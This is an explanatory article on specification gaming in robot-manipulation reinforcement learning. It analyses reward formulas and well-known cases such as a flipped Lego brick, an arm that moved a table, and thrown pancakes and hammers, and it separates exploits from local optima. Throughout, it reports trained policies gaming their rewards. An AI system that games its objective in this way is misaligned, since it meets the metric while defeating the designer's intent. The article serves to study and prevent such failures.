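# Specification gaming in robot manipulation: how policies exploit rewards for height and nearness

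## How a robot is paid for height and nearness

Robot manipulation is the part of robotics that deals with handling objects, such as grasping, lifting and stacking them. Researchers often train robots to do this by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which a program scores the robot's behaviour with a number, called the reward, and a training algorithm changes the behaviour to increase that number. A goal like "stack the bricks" is hard to express as a formula, so the designers who write the scoring rule usually base it on measurable stand-ins, such as an object's height or its distance from the gripper.

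A robot can sometimes score well on a proxy reward without doing the task. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use the title term for behaviour that meets the literal wording of an objective but not the outcome the designer intended. Researchers also call this reward hacking when the objective is a reward function. In two well-known cases, one robot arm flipped a brick instead of stacking it, and another moved a table instead of the block on top of it.

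### The training loop

A robot arm learning to lift a small cube from a table is usually trained in a physics simulator. At each time step, the simulator supplies an observation, a list of numbers such as the angles and speeds of the arm's joints and the position of the cube. The policy, a learned rule that is usually a neural network, turns those numbers into motor commands. The simulator then moves the scene forward by a fraction of a second, and the reward function computes a number from the result. In robosuite, a simulation toolkit for manipulation, this cycle runs 20 times per simulated second by default.

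An episode is one attempt at the task. In the cube-lifting task of DexSuite, another simulation package, an episode ends when the cube reaches its target height roughly above the right spot, when the gripper leaves the permitted workspace, or when 600 steps have passed. Time limits differ between packages. The default in robosuite is 1,000 steps, or 50 simulated seconds, while some tasks allow only 50 steps.

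The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, and the aim of training is to make it as large as possible. The algorithm runs many episodes, compares their returns, shifts the policy towards the actions that came before higher returns, and repeats. The example in Isaac Lab - Arena's *Franka Lift Object Task* needs 12,000 rounds on 512 simulated copies of the scene, which take about six hours on a single graphics card.

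Nothing in this loop tells the policy to lift the cube. The designer's wishes reach it only through the reward and the rules that start and end an episode. And because the return is a sum over time, a small payment at every step can outweigh a large payment that comes once. (Most algorithms discount later rewards slightly, which limits how much a long trickle of payments can be worth but does not remove the effect.)

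### A lifting reward, term by term

SAPIEN's *Basic Manipulation*, a tutorial for a robot simulator, prints a complete lifting reward in a few lines of code. The cube has sides of 4 cm, and the task is to raise it by 2 cm. At each step the arm earns

reward = [1 − tanh(10 × *d*)] + max(0, *h*) / 0.02

where *d* is the distance in metres from the hand to the cube and *h* is how far the cube has risen above its resting position, also in metres. Once *h* passes 0.02 the code adds 100 and marks the episode as finished.

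The first term rewards nearness, to draw the hand to the cube. The function tanh starts at 0 and levels off at 1, so the reward is close to zero at 30 cm, 0.24 at 10 cm and 0.90 at 1 cm. The second term rewards height with half a point per centimetre, and the formula sets no upper limit on it. Success adds a bonus of 100. SAPIEN's code does not check whether the fingers hold the cube, and it does not penalize wild movement.

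Other designers add terms for both. A grasp term rewards the stage between reaching and lifting, when the fingers close but distance and height change little. In robosuite, this reward is 0.25. ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.pick_cube* defines a slightly harder task, in which the arm must carry the cube to a goal point up to 30 cm above the table and then keep still. The rewards per step compare as follows.

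| Paid for | SAPIEN | robosuite | ManiSkill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand near the cube | up to 1 | up to 1 | up to 1 |
| Cube in the grasp | nothing | 0.25 | 1 |
| Cube raised, or near its goal | 0.5 per cm of rise | 1 once lifted | up to 1, only while grasped |
| Arm at rest | nothing | nothing | up to 1, only with the cube at its goal |
| Success | 100, and the episode ends | no separate bonus | total becomes 5 |

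ManiSkill sets the reward for a finished task at 5 so that, at any given step, it exceeds the reward for an unfinished one. The four partial rewards can never add up to more than 4.

Penalties on motion usually start as small deductions. The tutorial *Isaac Lab RL Grasping with the Nero Arm*, which builds on NVIDIA's Isaac Lab simulator, gives nearness a weight of 1 and lifting a weight of 15, and uses two terms, weighted 16 and 5, for carrying the cube to its target. It also penalises joint speed and abrupt changes of command, each with a weight of one ten-thousandth, and both weights rise a thousandfold after 10,000 steps. The increase is probably delayed because a heavy penalty at the start would favour an arm that never moves, whereas a late one smooths a motion the policy has already learned. MotrixLab's *Franka Lift Cube* follows the same schedule but rewards lifting only when the cube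 is more than 4 cm up and the hand is within 5 cm of it.

No theory determines these numbers. SAPIEN's tutorial describes such definitions as "usually heuristically designed", meaning that designers choose them by judgement and adjust them when training goes wrong.

### Why designers do not pay for success alone

The obvious way to avoid this is a sparse reward, which is given only when the task is complete. For the same lifting task, robosuite offers a sparse reward of 2.25 if the arm has lifted the cube and zero otherwise.

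A reward given only for success is hard to learn from at the start of training, when the policy's commands are close to random. To lift the cube by luck, the arm has to lower its open fingers on either side of it, close them, and rise while they stay closed. Suppose this happens in one episode out of a million. The other 999,999 return zero, and because the algorithm works by comparing returns, identical zeros provide no information about how to change the policy. Stacking is harder, because the arm must also carry the cube over a second one, line the two up and let go. If a random policy that had lifted a cube then placed it correctly one time in a thousand, the first success would take about a billion episodes.

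A shaping reward, an extra reward for partial progress, gives the algorithm feedback before the robot completes the task. Under SAPIEN's formula, a chance movement that brings the hand from 10 cm to 9 cm from its target raises the reward from 0.24 to 0.28. That is enough for the algorithm to make the movement more likely, and the next improvement starts from there.

Shaping, however, rewards the robot for states the designer does not want for their own sake. Krakovna and colleagues warn that it can change which policy is best under the reward, unless the shaping is potential-based, meaning that it rewards changes in a measure of progress so that progress made and then undone cancels out. They also point out that the condition for final success can be wrong even without shaping. A sparse reward therefore avoids errors from shaping but not errors in the success condition. If the designer describes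 a stacked brick only by the height of its bottom face, a flipped brick qualifies.

### Exploits and local optima

When a trained arm does something other than lift the cube, there are two possible explanations. The behaviour may be a reward-maximising exploit, which earns a higher return than lifting. Or it may be a local optimum, which earns less than lifting but more than any slightly different behaviour, so training settles on it.

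SAPIEN's formula can, in theory, reward a policy more for stalling than for finishing. The tutorial code sets no time limit, so suppose a user adds one of 1,000 steps. A policy grips the cube and holds it 1.9 cm up, just below the height that counts as success. With the hand 5 cm from the cube's centre, it earns 0.54 for nearness and 0.95 for height at each step, or about 1,340 over 900 steps. A policy that lifts the cube past the success height earns slightly more than 100, and the episode ends. Discounting later rewards by 1 per cent a step, a common setting, narrows the gap to roughly 149 against 101, but stalling still earns more. With the same formula and a limit of 50 steps, stalling throughout earns at most 75, so finishing earns more. These figures are calculated from published code, and SAPIEN reports no policy that behaved this way.

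Under robosuite's shaped reward, an arm that hovers beside the cube earns at most 1 per step, or 1,000 in a 1,000-step episode. An arm that spends 100 steps lifting the cube and then holds it up earns 2.25 for each of the remaining 900 steps, which is over 2,000. Training can still stall at hovering, even though lifting clearly earns more. Most small variations on hovering knock the cube away or close the fingers on air, and both lose some of the reward for nearness. The arm earns the rewards for grasping and lifting only when it completes a whole sequence of movements.

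Something like this may explain the failure described in *RL Lift env can't train successfully*, a post on NVIDIA's developer forum. A user put a different robot into a lifting task that worked with the standard arm, and found that the new one "could only go close but not pick up". This is consistent with a local optimum, but also with several other faults, because the user had also changed the cube's starting positions and removed one of the motion terms. The symptom alone is not enough to identify the cause.

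The distinction matters because the repairs differ. With an exploit, the training algorithm is working as intended, so more training or a better algorithm will only entrench the behaviour. The designer has to change the reward, the time limit or the rule that ends the episode. Krakovna and colleagues blame the specification in such cases and expect the problem to grow as algorithms improve, since a strong algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss.

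With a local optimum, the reward already ranks the outcomes correctly, but the algorithm lacks experience of the better one. Designers can supply that experience with human demonstrations, more random exploration, or episodes that begin with the cube already between the fingers. A better algorithm helps in this case. Extra shaping may also help, but it risks creating an exploit.

The designer can tell the two apart by scripting or demonstrating one proper lift, computing its return under the reward as written, and comparing that with the return of the behaviour the policy learned. This requires the full reward, the time limit and the discount, and published accounts of strange robot behaviour often omit at least one of them.

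### The catalogues

Most people who know these cases know them from a list that Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, published on her blog in April 2018. It had 30 entries, gathered from earlier collections by Gwern Branwen, Catherine Olsson, Joel Lehman, Alex Irpan and others, and she invited readers to submit more. The blog post, which is copied in Longterm Wiki's *specification gaming examples database*, limits the list to behaviours that are clearly hacks and excludes solutions that are merely suboptimal. Read strictly, that rule leaves out local optima. The first reader to comment on the post objected that "gaming" suggests a system that knows what the user wants and decides to violate it. The objection is fair for the policies described here, which receive a numerical reward in training but no information about its purpose. The term is still used, and it describes the relation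 between a behaviour and an objective without implying a motive.

By April 2020 the list had grown to around 60 examples, according to the essay by Krakovna and colleagues that DeepMind published that month. The essay sorts the cases by cause, including badly designed shaping, incomplete descriptions of success, errors in human feedback and simulator bugs. The list has grown slowly since. An unofficial copy, *Specification Gaming Examples*, stored in April 2024, has 62 entries, and Krakovna mentions more than 70 in an undated conversation, AI Impacts' *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence*. The essay remains a standard reference, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's report *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) still takes its early examples from it.

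Only seven of the 62 entries in the 2024 copy of the collection concern a robot arm or hand that handles an object. The rest are mostly video games, simulated creatures and evolved programs. As their original source, three of the seven link to a research paper, two to a laboratory's blog post, one to a GitHub issue and one to a project page for a pancake-tossing robot. Other entries cite a tweet about a robot vacuum cleaner, several videos and a comment on a news forum.

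The entries are short, typically a sentence or two with a link to a clip. They show that somebody saw a behaviour, but few report how many training runs produced it, what else the reward included, or whether correcting the reward eliminated it. A short description can also be misleading about a detail that matters for fixing the reward. The 2020 essay describes the Lego arm as rewarded for the height of the brick's bottom face, whereas the list describes it as rewarded for getting that face above a threshold. A reply to reader feedback on *Specification gaming*, on the forum LessWrong, supports the list's description. According to the reply, the arm received a fixed shaping reward for grasping the brick if the bottom face was above 3 cm, and extra height did not increase the reward.

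## A flipped brick and a moved table: measuring from the wrong point

*Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov, Heess and colleagues, 2017) tested whether a general-purpose learning algorithm could master brick stacking with little enough practice for a real robot. The DeepMind team succeeded in simulation, but ran into three unexpected failures while designing the reward. In one, which the paper describes in part of a sentence, the policy flipped the brick because the reward measured height from the wrong point on it.

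### The stacking task and its reward

The simulated arm copies a Jaco, a commercial arm that the team also had in its laboratory. It has nine joints that move independently, six in the arm and three in the fingers. Two Lego Duplo bricks lie loose on a table, and the task is to pick up brick 1 and stack it on brick 2. An episode lasts 150 steps of 50 milliseconds, or 7.5 seconds. At each step the policy receives the angles and speeds of the joints, the position and orientation of both bricks, and the distance from each brick to the "pinch site", roughly the point where the fingertips would meet if the hand closed. The policy then sets the speed of every joint.

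The arm learned nothing from a sparse reward of 1 for each time step in which the bricks were stacked, so Popov and colleagues divided the task into stages and rewarded each one.

| Stage | Condition | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Pinch site inside a box around brick 1 | 0.125 |
| Grasp | Brick 1 at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Stack | Brick 1 in place on brick 2 | 1 |
| Reaching, smooth term | Rises as the pinch site nears brick 1 | 0 to 0.125 |
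| Stacking, smooth term | Rises as a grasped brick 1 nears its place on brick 2 | 0.25 to 0.5 |

At each step the arm receives only the reward for the most advanced stage whose condition holds, so once it has lifted brick 1 it receives 0.25 instead of the 0.125 for reaching. The smooth terms have the form 1 − tanh²(*w* × *d*), where *d* is a distance and *w* a scaling constant. Like the nearness term in SAPIEN's formula, this expression falls from 1 towards 0 as the distance grows. In the full version of the reward, the arm's reward therefore climbs from 0.25 towards 0.5 as it carries brick 1 towards brick 2.

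### How a flip counted as a grasp

The policy earns the grasp reward when the brick reaches a certain height, regardless of what the hand is doing. Popov and colleagues justify this in their reward table by saying that such a height is "only possible if the arm is holding the brick". If that were always true, height would be a reliable proxy for grasping.

A greater height shows that the brick has been lifted only for some choices of reference point, the point on the brick whose height the code reads. When a brick sits on a table, some of its points are at table level and others are a few centimetres up, and turning it over swaps them. Popov and colleagues attribute the flip to a grasp reward "calculated with the wrong reference point on the brick". Irpan (2018), a researcher who worked in robotics, says in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, an essay on failed training runs,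 that the reference point was the bottom face.

The bottom face seems a sensible reference point because its height is zero when the brick stands on the table. For a cube-shaped brick with 3.2 cm sides, ignoring the studs, three possible reference points have these heights in centimetres.

| Pose of the brick | Middle of the bottom face | Centre of the brick | Lowest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright on the table | 0 | 1.6 | 0 |
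| On its side | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Upside down on the table | 3.2 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Upright, 3.2 cm up in the hand | 3.2 | 4.8 | 3.2 |

When a brick 3.2 cm tall lies upside down on the table, its bottom face is as high as that of an upright brick the arm has lifted by 3.2 cm. Both faces are above the 3 cm threshold, so both bricks earn 0.25. The 3.2 cm height is an example, because Popov and colleagues do not give the size of their bricks. A flip earns the reward only if the brick is taller than 3 cm.

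Measuring height from the centre prevents a policy from earning the reward by flipping a cube, but it doesn't work for every shape. When a brick 6.4 cm long stands on end, its centre is 3.2 cm above the table, so tipping it up would earn the reward again. Measuring from the lowest point is safer because that point stays at zero in every pose on the table. A simulator can find it by taking the lowest of the brick's eight corners. It is unclear which point finally replaced the faulty one, because Popov and colleagues define the height in their formulas only as that of brick 1 "above table".

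Even the height of the brick's lowest point doesn't show what is holding the brick up. In the example, a brick lying crookedly on top of brick 2 is also more than 3 cm above the table, so it would count as grasped even with the hand nowhere near it.

### A fixed reward, whatever the height

In the published formulas, the reward is fixed. The grasp condition is either true or false, and it is worth 0.25 at any height above the threshold. Popular accounts of the case, including Irpan's and the 2020 essay by Krakovna and colleagues, make the reward sound as if it grew with height, but Krakovna later corrected this.

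The correction changes which behaviour is best. If the reward had been proportional to the height of the bottom face, an upside-down 3.2 cm brick on top of brick 2 would have earned twice as much as one flipped on the table, and a brick high in the air would have earned many times as much. Flipping would have been a poor result, and a better algorithm would probably have found a behaviour that earned more.

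Under a fixed reward, extra height adds nothing. Placing the brick upside down on brick 2 takes a grasp, a turn and a careful release, but it satisfies the grasp condition no better than rolling the brick over where it lies, so the reward gave no incentive to attempt it. A height cap, which stops rewarding height above some limit, would not have helped, because the reward already did not increase with height.

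The essay also presents the flip as the result of a badly described final outcome. Its fuller description of a stack requires the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. But the flip earned an intermediate reward, and Popov and colleagues had a separate condition for the finished stack, which requires the centre of brick 1 to lie within a small box around the correct position above brick 2. This condition does not check which way up brick 1 is, so the essay's first requirement would still have been a useful addition. An upside-down brick would rest stud against stud and sit slightly too high. It might still pass, depending on the size of the box, which Popov and colleagues do not state.

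Whether the flip is an exploit depends on what it is compared with. Actually lifting the brick earns the same 0.25 per step but takes longer to start earning it, so flipping gives a higher return. Stacking gives a higher return than either. A brick that lay flipped for all 150 steps would earn 37.5 in grasp reward, or 75 with the smooth stacking term at its maximum, while the policies that stacked reliably had average returns above 100. In the full task, an arm that flips the brick and stops there has reached a local optimum.

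### Bad grips and unfinished stacks

The other two failures involved no measurement error. In one, the rewards for reaching and grasping led the arm to a grip that was unsuitable for stacking. Popov and colleagues do not describe the grip, but their formulas show how it could arise. Lifting the brick with fingers wrapped under it earns the same 0.25 as lifting it by its sides. The difference matters only during stacking, when fingers under the brick would sit between the two bricks and get in the way. By then the policy has learned the bad grip, and many of the small changes that might lead to a better one would make it drop the brick.

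In the remaining failure, the arm did not stack the bricks, because the grasp reward stopped before the stack reward started. This probably happened as the arm lowered brick 1 into place, when the brick briefly no longer counted as lifted but did not yet count as stacked.

The arm would earn more by crossing the gap and stacking the brick than by continuing to hold it. Popov and colleagues do not give the gap's length, so suppose it lasts four steps, a fifth of a second. Crossing it loses the arm at most 4 × 0.25 = 1.0 in reward. Stacking then earns 1 per step, 0.75 more than holding, so the arm is ahead after two steps of stacking. With 70 steps left in the episode, holding the brick earns 17.5 and stacking it earns 66. Continuing to hold the brick is therefore a local optimum.

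Training can settle there because early attempts at stacking mostly fail. If a failed attempt knocks the brick away and earns nothing for the rest of the episode, an attempt with 70 steps left must succeed more than about 27 per cent of the time (17.5 divided by 66) to earn more on average than holding the brick. Below that rate, attempts lower the average return, so the algorithm moves the policy back towards holding.

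The smooth stacking term has two opposing effects. It increases the reward for holding brick 1 just above brick 2 to almost 0.5 per step, which raises the break-even success rate to about 53 per cent. It also encourages the arm to move the brick to the one place from which stacking is easy, so attempts are more likely to succeed. The second effect seems to have been stronger, since the arm learned the full task from ordinary starting positions only when the reward included the smooth terms.

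Popov and colleagues show examples of the failures in a video but do not report how often each occurred. Two of the three failures fit Irpan's observation that poor local optima are much more common than reward hacking.

### What made stacking work

The team compared four versions of the reward and trained ten policies on each, starting from different random networks. With the stack reward alone, none made progress on the full task. Adding the grasp reward taught the arm to grasp, but slowly. Adding the reach reward as well made it learn to grasp sooner, but it learned nothing beyond that. With the full composite reward, which also included the smooth terms, the arm learned to stack in fewer than 10 million steps, which would take 16 robots less than ten hours.

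The second measure was to change where episodes begin, which Popov and colleagues call "instructive starting states". In the simpler form, some episodes started with brick 1 already in the gripper. The arm then encountered the stack reward early in training, and some policies learned the full task from the grasp and stack rewards alone. In the other form, each episode started at a random point along a successful attempt by a previously trained policy. With only the sparse stack reward, every run then produced a reliable policy within 1 million steps, or less than an hour on 16 robots. But this requires a policy or a human demonstrator that can already do the task.

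This second form also removes the cause of two of the failures. Without a grasp reward, the arm gets nothing for flipping a brick and has no reward to lose on the way to stacking. In the final test, across 1,000 trials from random starts, the arm stacked the bricks 95.5 per cent of the time. It succeeded 99.2 per cent of the time on grasping alone and 98.2 per cent when it started with the brick in hand.

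### The arm that moved the table

A reward can also go wrong when the point it measures from is free to move. The collection *Specification Gaming Examples* lists a robot arm that was supposed to slide a block to a target position on a table but moved the table instead. The entry cites a bug report that a user named Chopra filed in 2018 as issue 920 of OpenAI Gym, a widely used library of training environments. The collection includes no video and no explanation of how the arm moved the table, but it lists the environment as FetchPush-v0, whose rules are public.

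OpenAI published the Fetch tasks in a set of eight simulated robot environments. The announcement, *Ingredients for robotics research*, came with code for hindsight experience replay, the training method that Chopra's arm used. The method stores a failed attempt again as if the block's final position had been the goal, so the algorithm can learn from attempts that missed the real goal.

Farama's *Push*, the current documentation of the task, describes an arm that pushes with its gripper locked shut and has 50 steps, or two seconds. The reward is −1 at each step while the block is more than 5 cm from the goal and 0 once it is closer. The code measures the positions of the block and the goal in global coordinates, from a fixed origin in the simulated room. The policy receives 25 numbers about the gripper and the block, and none about the table.

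Suppose the block lies 12 cm to the right of its goal. The intended solution is to push the block 12 cm to the left across the table. If the table can slide, the policy can instead push the table 12 cm to the left, which carries the block along while the goal stays fixed in the room. Either way, the distance between block and goal falls to zero, and so does the penalty.

Hindsight experience replay may have made this exploit easier to discover. If the arm bumped the table during early training and shifted the block by 10 cm, the method would have stored the bump as a successful way to move the block that far. The default reward in FetchPush contains no shaping, so the mistake lies in the test for success.

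### The target that fell with the table

Irpan tells a similar story about a friend who was training a simulated arm to reach towards a point above a table. The friend had defined the point relative to the table and had not anchored the table. The policy learned to slam the table so hard that it fell over. The target fell with it and happened to land next to the end of the arm.

This is weaker evidence than the Lego case. Irpan calls the stories he collected "secondhand accounts" and has seen no videos of them, though he finds them plausible. He does not name the friend, the simulator, or the reward. Still, the mechanism is easy to reconstruct if the reward depended on the distance from the hand to the target, as it usually does in reaching tasks.

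### Fixed and moving frames of reference

A frame of reference is the origin and axes from which a program measures positions. A frame attached to the room stays put, while one attached to a table moves and turns with the table. To compare positions from different frames, the program first converts them to the same one. If the table is at position *t* in the room and does not turn, an object at position *b* in the table's frame is at *t* + *b* in the room.

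In the Gym task the reward depends on the distance between *t* + *b*, the block's position in the room, and a fixed goal *g*. The designer wanted the arm to change *b*, but changing *t* reduces the distance just as well. In Irpan's story the target sits at a fixed offset *q* from the table, so the reward depends on the distance between the hand and *t* + *q*. The intended solution is to move the hand, and again changing *t* is an alternative. (A table that topples also rotates *q*, which can carry the target a long way.)

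The two cases need opposite changes to the reference frame. In the Gym task, the designer can measure both the block and the goal from the table. Shoving the table then brings the block no closer to the goal, because the two move together. The arm could still hold the block in place and drag the table underneath it, but the block would at least end up on the right part of the table. In Irpan's case, the designer can fix the target's position in the room, so that knocking over the table doesn't move the target.

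A moving frame can be the right choice. Popov and colleagues measure whether brick 1 is on brick 2 in a frame attached to brick 2, because that brick can slide on the table. Two stacked bricks stay stacked after a nudge, but with a frame fixed to the room, the researchers would have counted the nudged pair as a failure. The right frame depends on whether the task concerns the relation between two objects or a particular place in the room.

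In a simulator, the simplest repair for both table cases is to anchor the table. This keeps *t* constant and closes the loophole whichever frame the reward uses. Farama's version history for the task starts at version 1 and mentions no change to the table. The reward still compares global positions, so whatever now prevents the trick must be in the simulated scene.

Anchoring is less dependable on a real robot, where a table may slide under a hard push, because training with an immovable table doesn't discourage a policy from pushing against it. The designer could end the episode whenever the table shifts, but with a reward of −1 per step, that rule could encourage the policy to shove the table. An arm that shoves it at step 5 would finish with −5, while one that tries and fails for all 50 steps would finish with −50. Irpan reports a similar case from a colleague, whose simulated agent learned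 to leave the permitted area at once because ending early lost less reward than carrying on. The designer therefore has to add a penalty for moving the table of at least 1 for each step skipped, which is 45 in this example.

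## Objects thrown instead of lifted

A reward for height can favour the wrong behaviour even when the designer measures height from the right point in a fixed reference frame. A cube at the top of a throw can be as high as a cube in a raised hand, and a reward that depends only on height is the same for both. The best-known examples of throwing, which involve a pancake and a hammer, come from informal accounts, while the most detailed measurements come from a robot whose task was to throw.

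### The pancake arm

In 2018 the developer Christine Barron tried to train a simulated arm to make pancakes, using the game engine Unity. The arm had three rigid segments and a pan, and the learning program set the torque at each joint. The arm earned a small reward for every frame, and the session ended when the pancake hit the floor. Barron expected this to teach the arm to keep the pancake in the pan, but the arm flung the pancake as far as it could, which kept it in the air longer.

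The collection *Specification Gaming Examples* describes the arm as throwing the pancake "as high in the air as possible" to maximise its time off the ground. Barron pointed out that the arm would have earned more reward by keeping the pancake in the pan, and thought that training had got stuck. The throw was therefore a local optimum, although the collection's description makes it sound like the best available strategy. Read strictly, the collection's own rule excludes local optima.

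A rough calculation shows how training could get stuck on throwing. Suppose the pan is 1 m above the floor and a session lasts 10 seconds. A pancake that slides off the pan lands after 0.45 seconds. If the arm throws it upwards at 5 m/s, it stays up for 1.19 seconds, and at 10 m/s for 2.13 seconds. Each slightly harder throw earns slightly more, so the algorithm can easily learn to throw through small improvements. Keeping the pancake in the pan for the whole session would earn nearly five times as much as the 10 m/s throw. But an arm that already throws would first have to throw more gently, and lose reward, before it learned to balance.

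Barron then added a reward for keeping the pancake close to the centre of the pan. The arm now kept it there until the end of the session, with jerky movements that Barron reduced by adjusting friction and drag. This fits the diagnosis of a local optimum, because the new term rewarded small improvements in balancing. (Barron later trained the arm to toss pancakes onto a plate, which made throwing the task.)

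This case is stronger evidence than most anecdotes because it has a named designer, a described reward and a clip of the behaviour. However, it is one person's project, with no count of how many training runs ended in a throw.

### The hammer

Irpan recounts an example heard either in a researcher's talk or from someone else who described the talk. The researcher was training a simulated hand to pick up a hammer and drive in a nail. At first the reward measured only how far the nail had gone into the hole, and the hand ignored the hammer and punched the nail in. After the designers added a reward for picking up the hammer, the hand picked it up but then threw it at the nail.

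Irpan's account of the hammer story gives neither the researcher's name nor the formula. Such stories are common in machine learning, but Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Finds A Way* that they "circulate primarily as informal cautionary tales or amusing anecdotes". The paper therefore collects 26 accounts from various branches of the field, 16 of them newly recounted by the scientists involved.

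The hammering task does appear in published research. *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations* (2017), which appeared a few months before Irpan's essay, describes a simulated hand that learned to use a hammer. Shaped rewards often produced unnatural movements, including an odd grip on the hammer. But an odd grip is very different from a throw, and nothing connects this project to the talk.

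*Leveraging Language for Accelerated Learning of Tool Manipulation* (2022) uses a reward for a similar task that shows how the story could be true. A simulated arm has 40 steps to hammer in a nail. At each step it earns up to 0.1 for having its gripper near the tool, up to 0.1 for having the tool near the nail, and up to 0.5 for the depth of the nail. Once the nail is fully in, the arm earns about 0.5 per step for depth, plus up to 0.2 if it keeps the gripper near the tool and the tool near the nail.

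| Behaviour | Gripper near hammer | Hammer near nail | Nail depth | Total per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds the hammer against the nail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Threw the hammer and stayed back | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Punched the nail, left the hammer behind | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Holding on to the hammer earns the most per step, but a throw may finish sooner. Suppose a throw drives the nail in at step 10, while carrying the hammer over and striking takes until step 20. The throw earns 0.6 per step for the remaining 30 steps, or 18. Over the same 30 steps, carrying and striking earns at most 0.2 per step for the first ten and 0.7 for the last twenty, or 16. With these weights, a policy gains by using the hammer, but it can sometimes earn more by throwing it than by holding it.

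A thrown hammer could drive the nail in if it carried enough energy. *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (2026) uses a current benchmark version of the hand-and-hammer task, in which friction on the nail is up to 15 newtons. Pushing the nail 5 cm against that force takes 0.75 joules, about the energy of a half-kilogram hammer thrown gently at 1.7 m/s. The benchmark counts the task as a success when the whole nail is in the board, so a throw that drove it in would pass.

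The 2022 arm could not have made that throw. Its commands allow at most 0.2 m/s along each axis, or about 0.35 m/s diagonally, and at that speed the same hammer has only 0.03 joules of kinetic energy. An arm that keeps hold of the hammer can continue to push after contact, but a thrown hammer has only the energy it had at release. The speed limit therefore prevents an exploit that the reward alone would allow.

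### Scoop-and-Toss

Kang, Baek and Lee (2025), in *Scoop-and-Toss*, tested what happens to a throwing policy when parts of its reward are missing. Their simulated four-legged robot has a scoop on one leg and a tray on its back. It has to pick up a 4 cm cube from the ground with the scoop and toss it into the tray. The main part of the reward at each step is

reward = 30 × *h* × exp(−4 × *d*)

where *h* is the height of the cube and *d* is its distance from the centre of the tray floor, both in metres. The robot also earns a bonus of 100 for getting the cube into the tray, and loses a little for jerky or wasteful movements.

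The exponential factor is 1 at the centre of the tray floor, 0.37 at a distance of 25 cm and 0.02 at 1 m. Because this factor multiplies the height, the policy can earn less for a cube high above the tray than for one lying in it. If the tray floor is 35 cm above the ground, the policy earns 10.5 per step for a cube at the centre of the floor and 4.4 for a cube directly above it at a height of 76 cm. Without the distance factor, the higher cube would bring 22.8 per step, so the policy would earn more for height than for landing the cube in the tray.

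Kang and colleagues retrained the policy with one part of the reward removed each time. They counted a toss whenever the cube rose above the centre of the tray, even if the robot had not scooped it up.

| Reward | Reached the cube | Scooped it | Tossed it | Loaded it | Peak height of tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% | 0.76 m |
| Without the height factor | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% | none |
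| Without the distance factor | 20% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0.89 m |
| Without the loading bonus | 27% | 15% | 14% | 11% | 1.07 m if loaded, 1.00 m if missed |

Without the distance factor, the robot never loaded the cube. It threw the cube only once, during a failed attempt to scoop it up, when the edge of the scoop hit the cube and flung it away. Kang and colleagues attribute this to a policy that maximized height without regard for nearness. That may be right, but one throw in about 100 trials could also be an accident, and a policy that had learned to fling cubes should have done it more often.

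The training schedule makes the failures harder to interpret. Training began with the cube about 5 cm in front of the scoop, and the program moved it further away only after the policy had loaded it in more than 80 per cent of recent attempts. A policy that could not load the cube therefore never practised walking to a distant one, yet in tests the cubes were up to 1.5 m away. This explains why three omissions all left the robot unable to reach most cubes. The results show that the robot needed the distance factor to learn the task under this schedule, but not what a policy would do with a height reward alone if it had practised at every distance.

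The result without the loading bonus is better evidence that a height reward encourages higher throws. The average peak rose from 0.76 m to about 1 m, as expected when height still earns a reward but a successful landing earns no bonus. Loading fell to 11 per cent, mainly because the robot often never reached the cube or failed to scoop it up, rather than because it threw higher. Of every 14 tosses, 11 still landed in the tray. The comparison has only one figure for each reward, with no spread across repeated training runs, and was done entirely in simulation.

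### When a throw earns more than a hold

Published reports of throwing under an ordinary lifting reward seem rare, although some recent reward functions guard against it. *Whole-Body Dexterity* (2026), for example, penalises an unsupported object that moves faster than 5 cm/s, and *Evolving Dexterous Robots from Scratch* (2026) rewards a robotic hand for holding an object still. Basic physics shows when throwing would earn a policy more reward if such terms were absent.

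Suppose an object leaves the height of the table straight upwards at speed *v*, with no air drag, and stays on the table after it lands. Gravity, *g*, is 9.81 m/s². The height after *t* seconds is

height = *v* × *t* − *g* × *t*² / 2

The object slows to a stop after *v*/*g* seconds and lands after 2*v*/*g* seconds. Its peak height is *v*²/(2*g*). Adding up the height over the whole flight, by integrating the formula from launch to landing, gives

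summed height = (2/3) × *v*³ / *g*²

When the reward is the object's height integrated over time, a throw scores two thirds of its peak height times its flight time. The intended behaviour in this example, holding the object 0.2 m above the table for 5 seconds, scores 1.0 metre-second.

| Behaviour | Peak height | Time off the table | Summed height |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold at 0.2 m | 0.20 m | 5.00 s | 1.00 m·s |
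| Throw at 2 m/s | 0.20 m | 0.41 s | 0.06 m·s |
| Throw at 4 m/s | 0.82 m | 0.82 s | 0.44 m·s |
| Throw at 5.25 m/s | 1.40 m | 1.07 s | 1.00 m·s |
| Throw at 6 m/s | 1.83 m | 1.22 s | 1.50 m·s |

Throwing an object at 4 m/s earns four times as much reward as holding it if the reward depends on peak height, but less than half as much if the reward adds up height over time. Throwing earns more than holding at speeds above about 2 m/s with the peak-height reward and about 5.2 m/s with the summed-height reward.

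*Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation* (2026) describes a comparison policy that earns a reward only when the cube rises above its previous maximum height. These rewards add up to the peak height, whether the cube was lifted or thrown. The designers adopted this rule because an earlier reward for height at every step had led the policy to hover partway up. The new rule removed the reason to hover, but without other changes it lowers the speed at which throwing becomes worthwhile.

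The other terms in that reward reduce the advantage of throwing. Height has a weight of 10, so a throw to 0.82 m earns 8.2 and a lift to 0.2 m earns 2. The policy also loses 1 per step for each metre between the gripper and the cube. If the thrown cube stays half a metre from the gripper for 13 steps, the penalty is 6.5, which is more than the extra 6.2 earned by throwing. Throwing therefore earns more than lifting only if the gripper quickly follows the cube or the episode ends soon after the throw.

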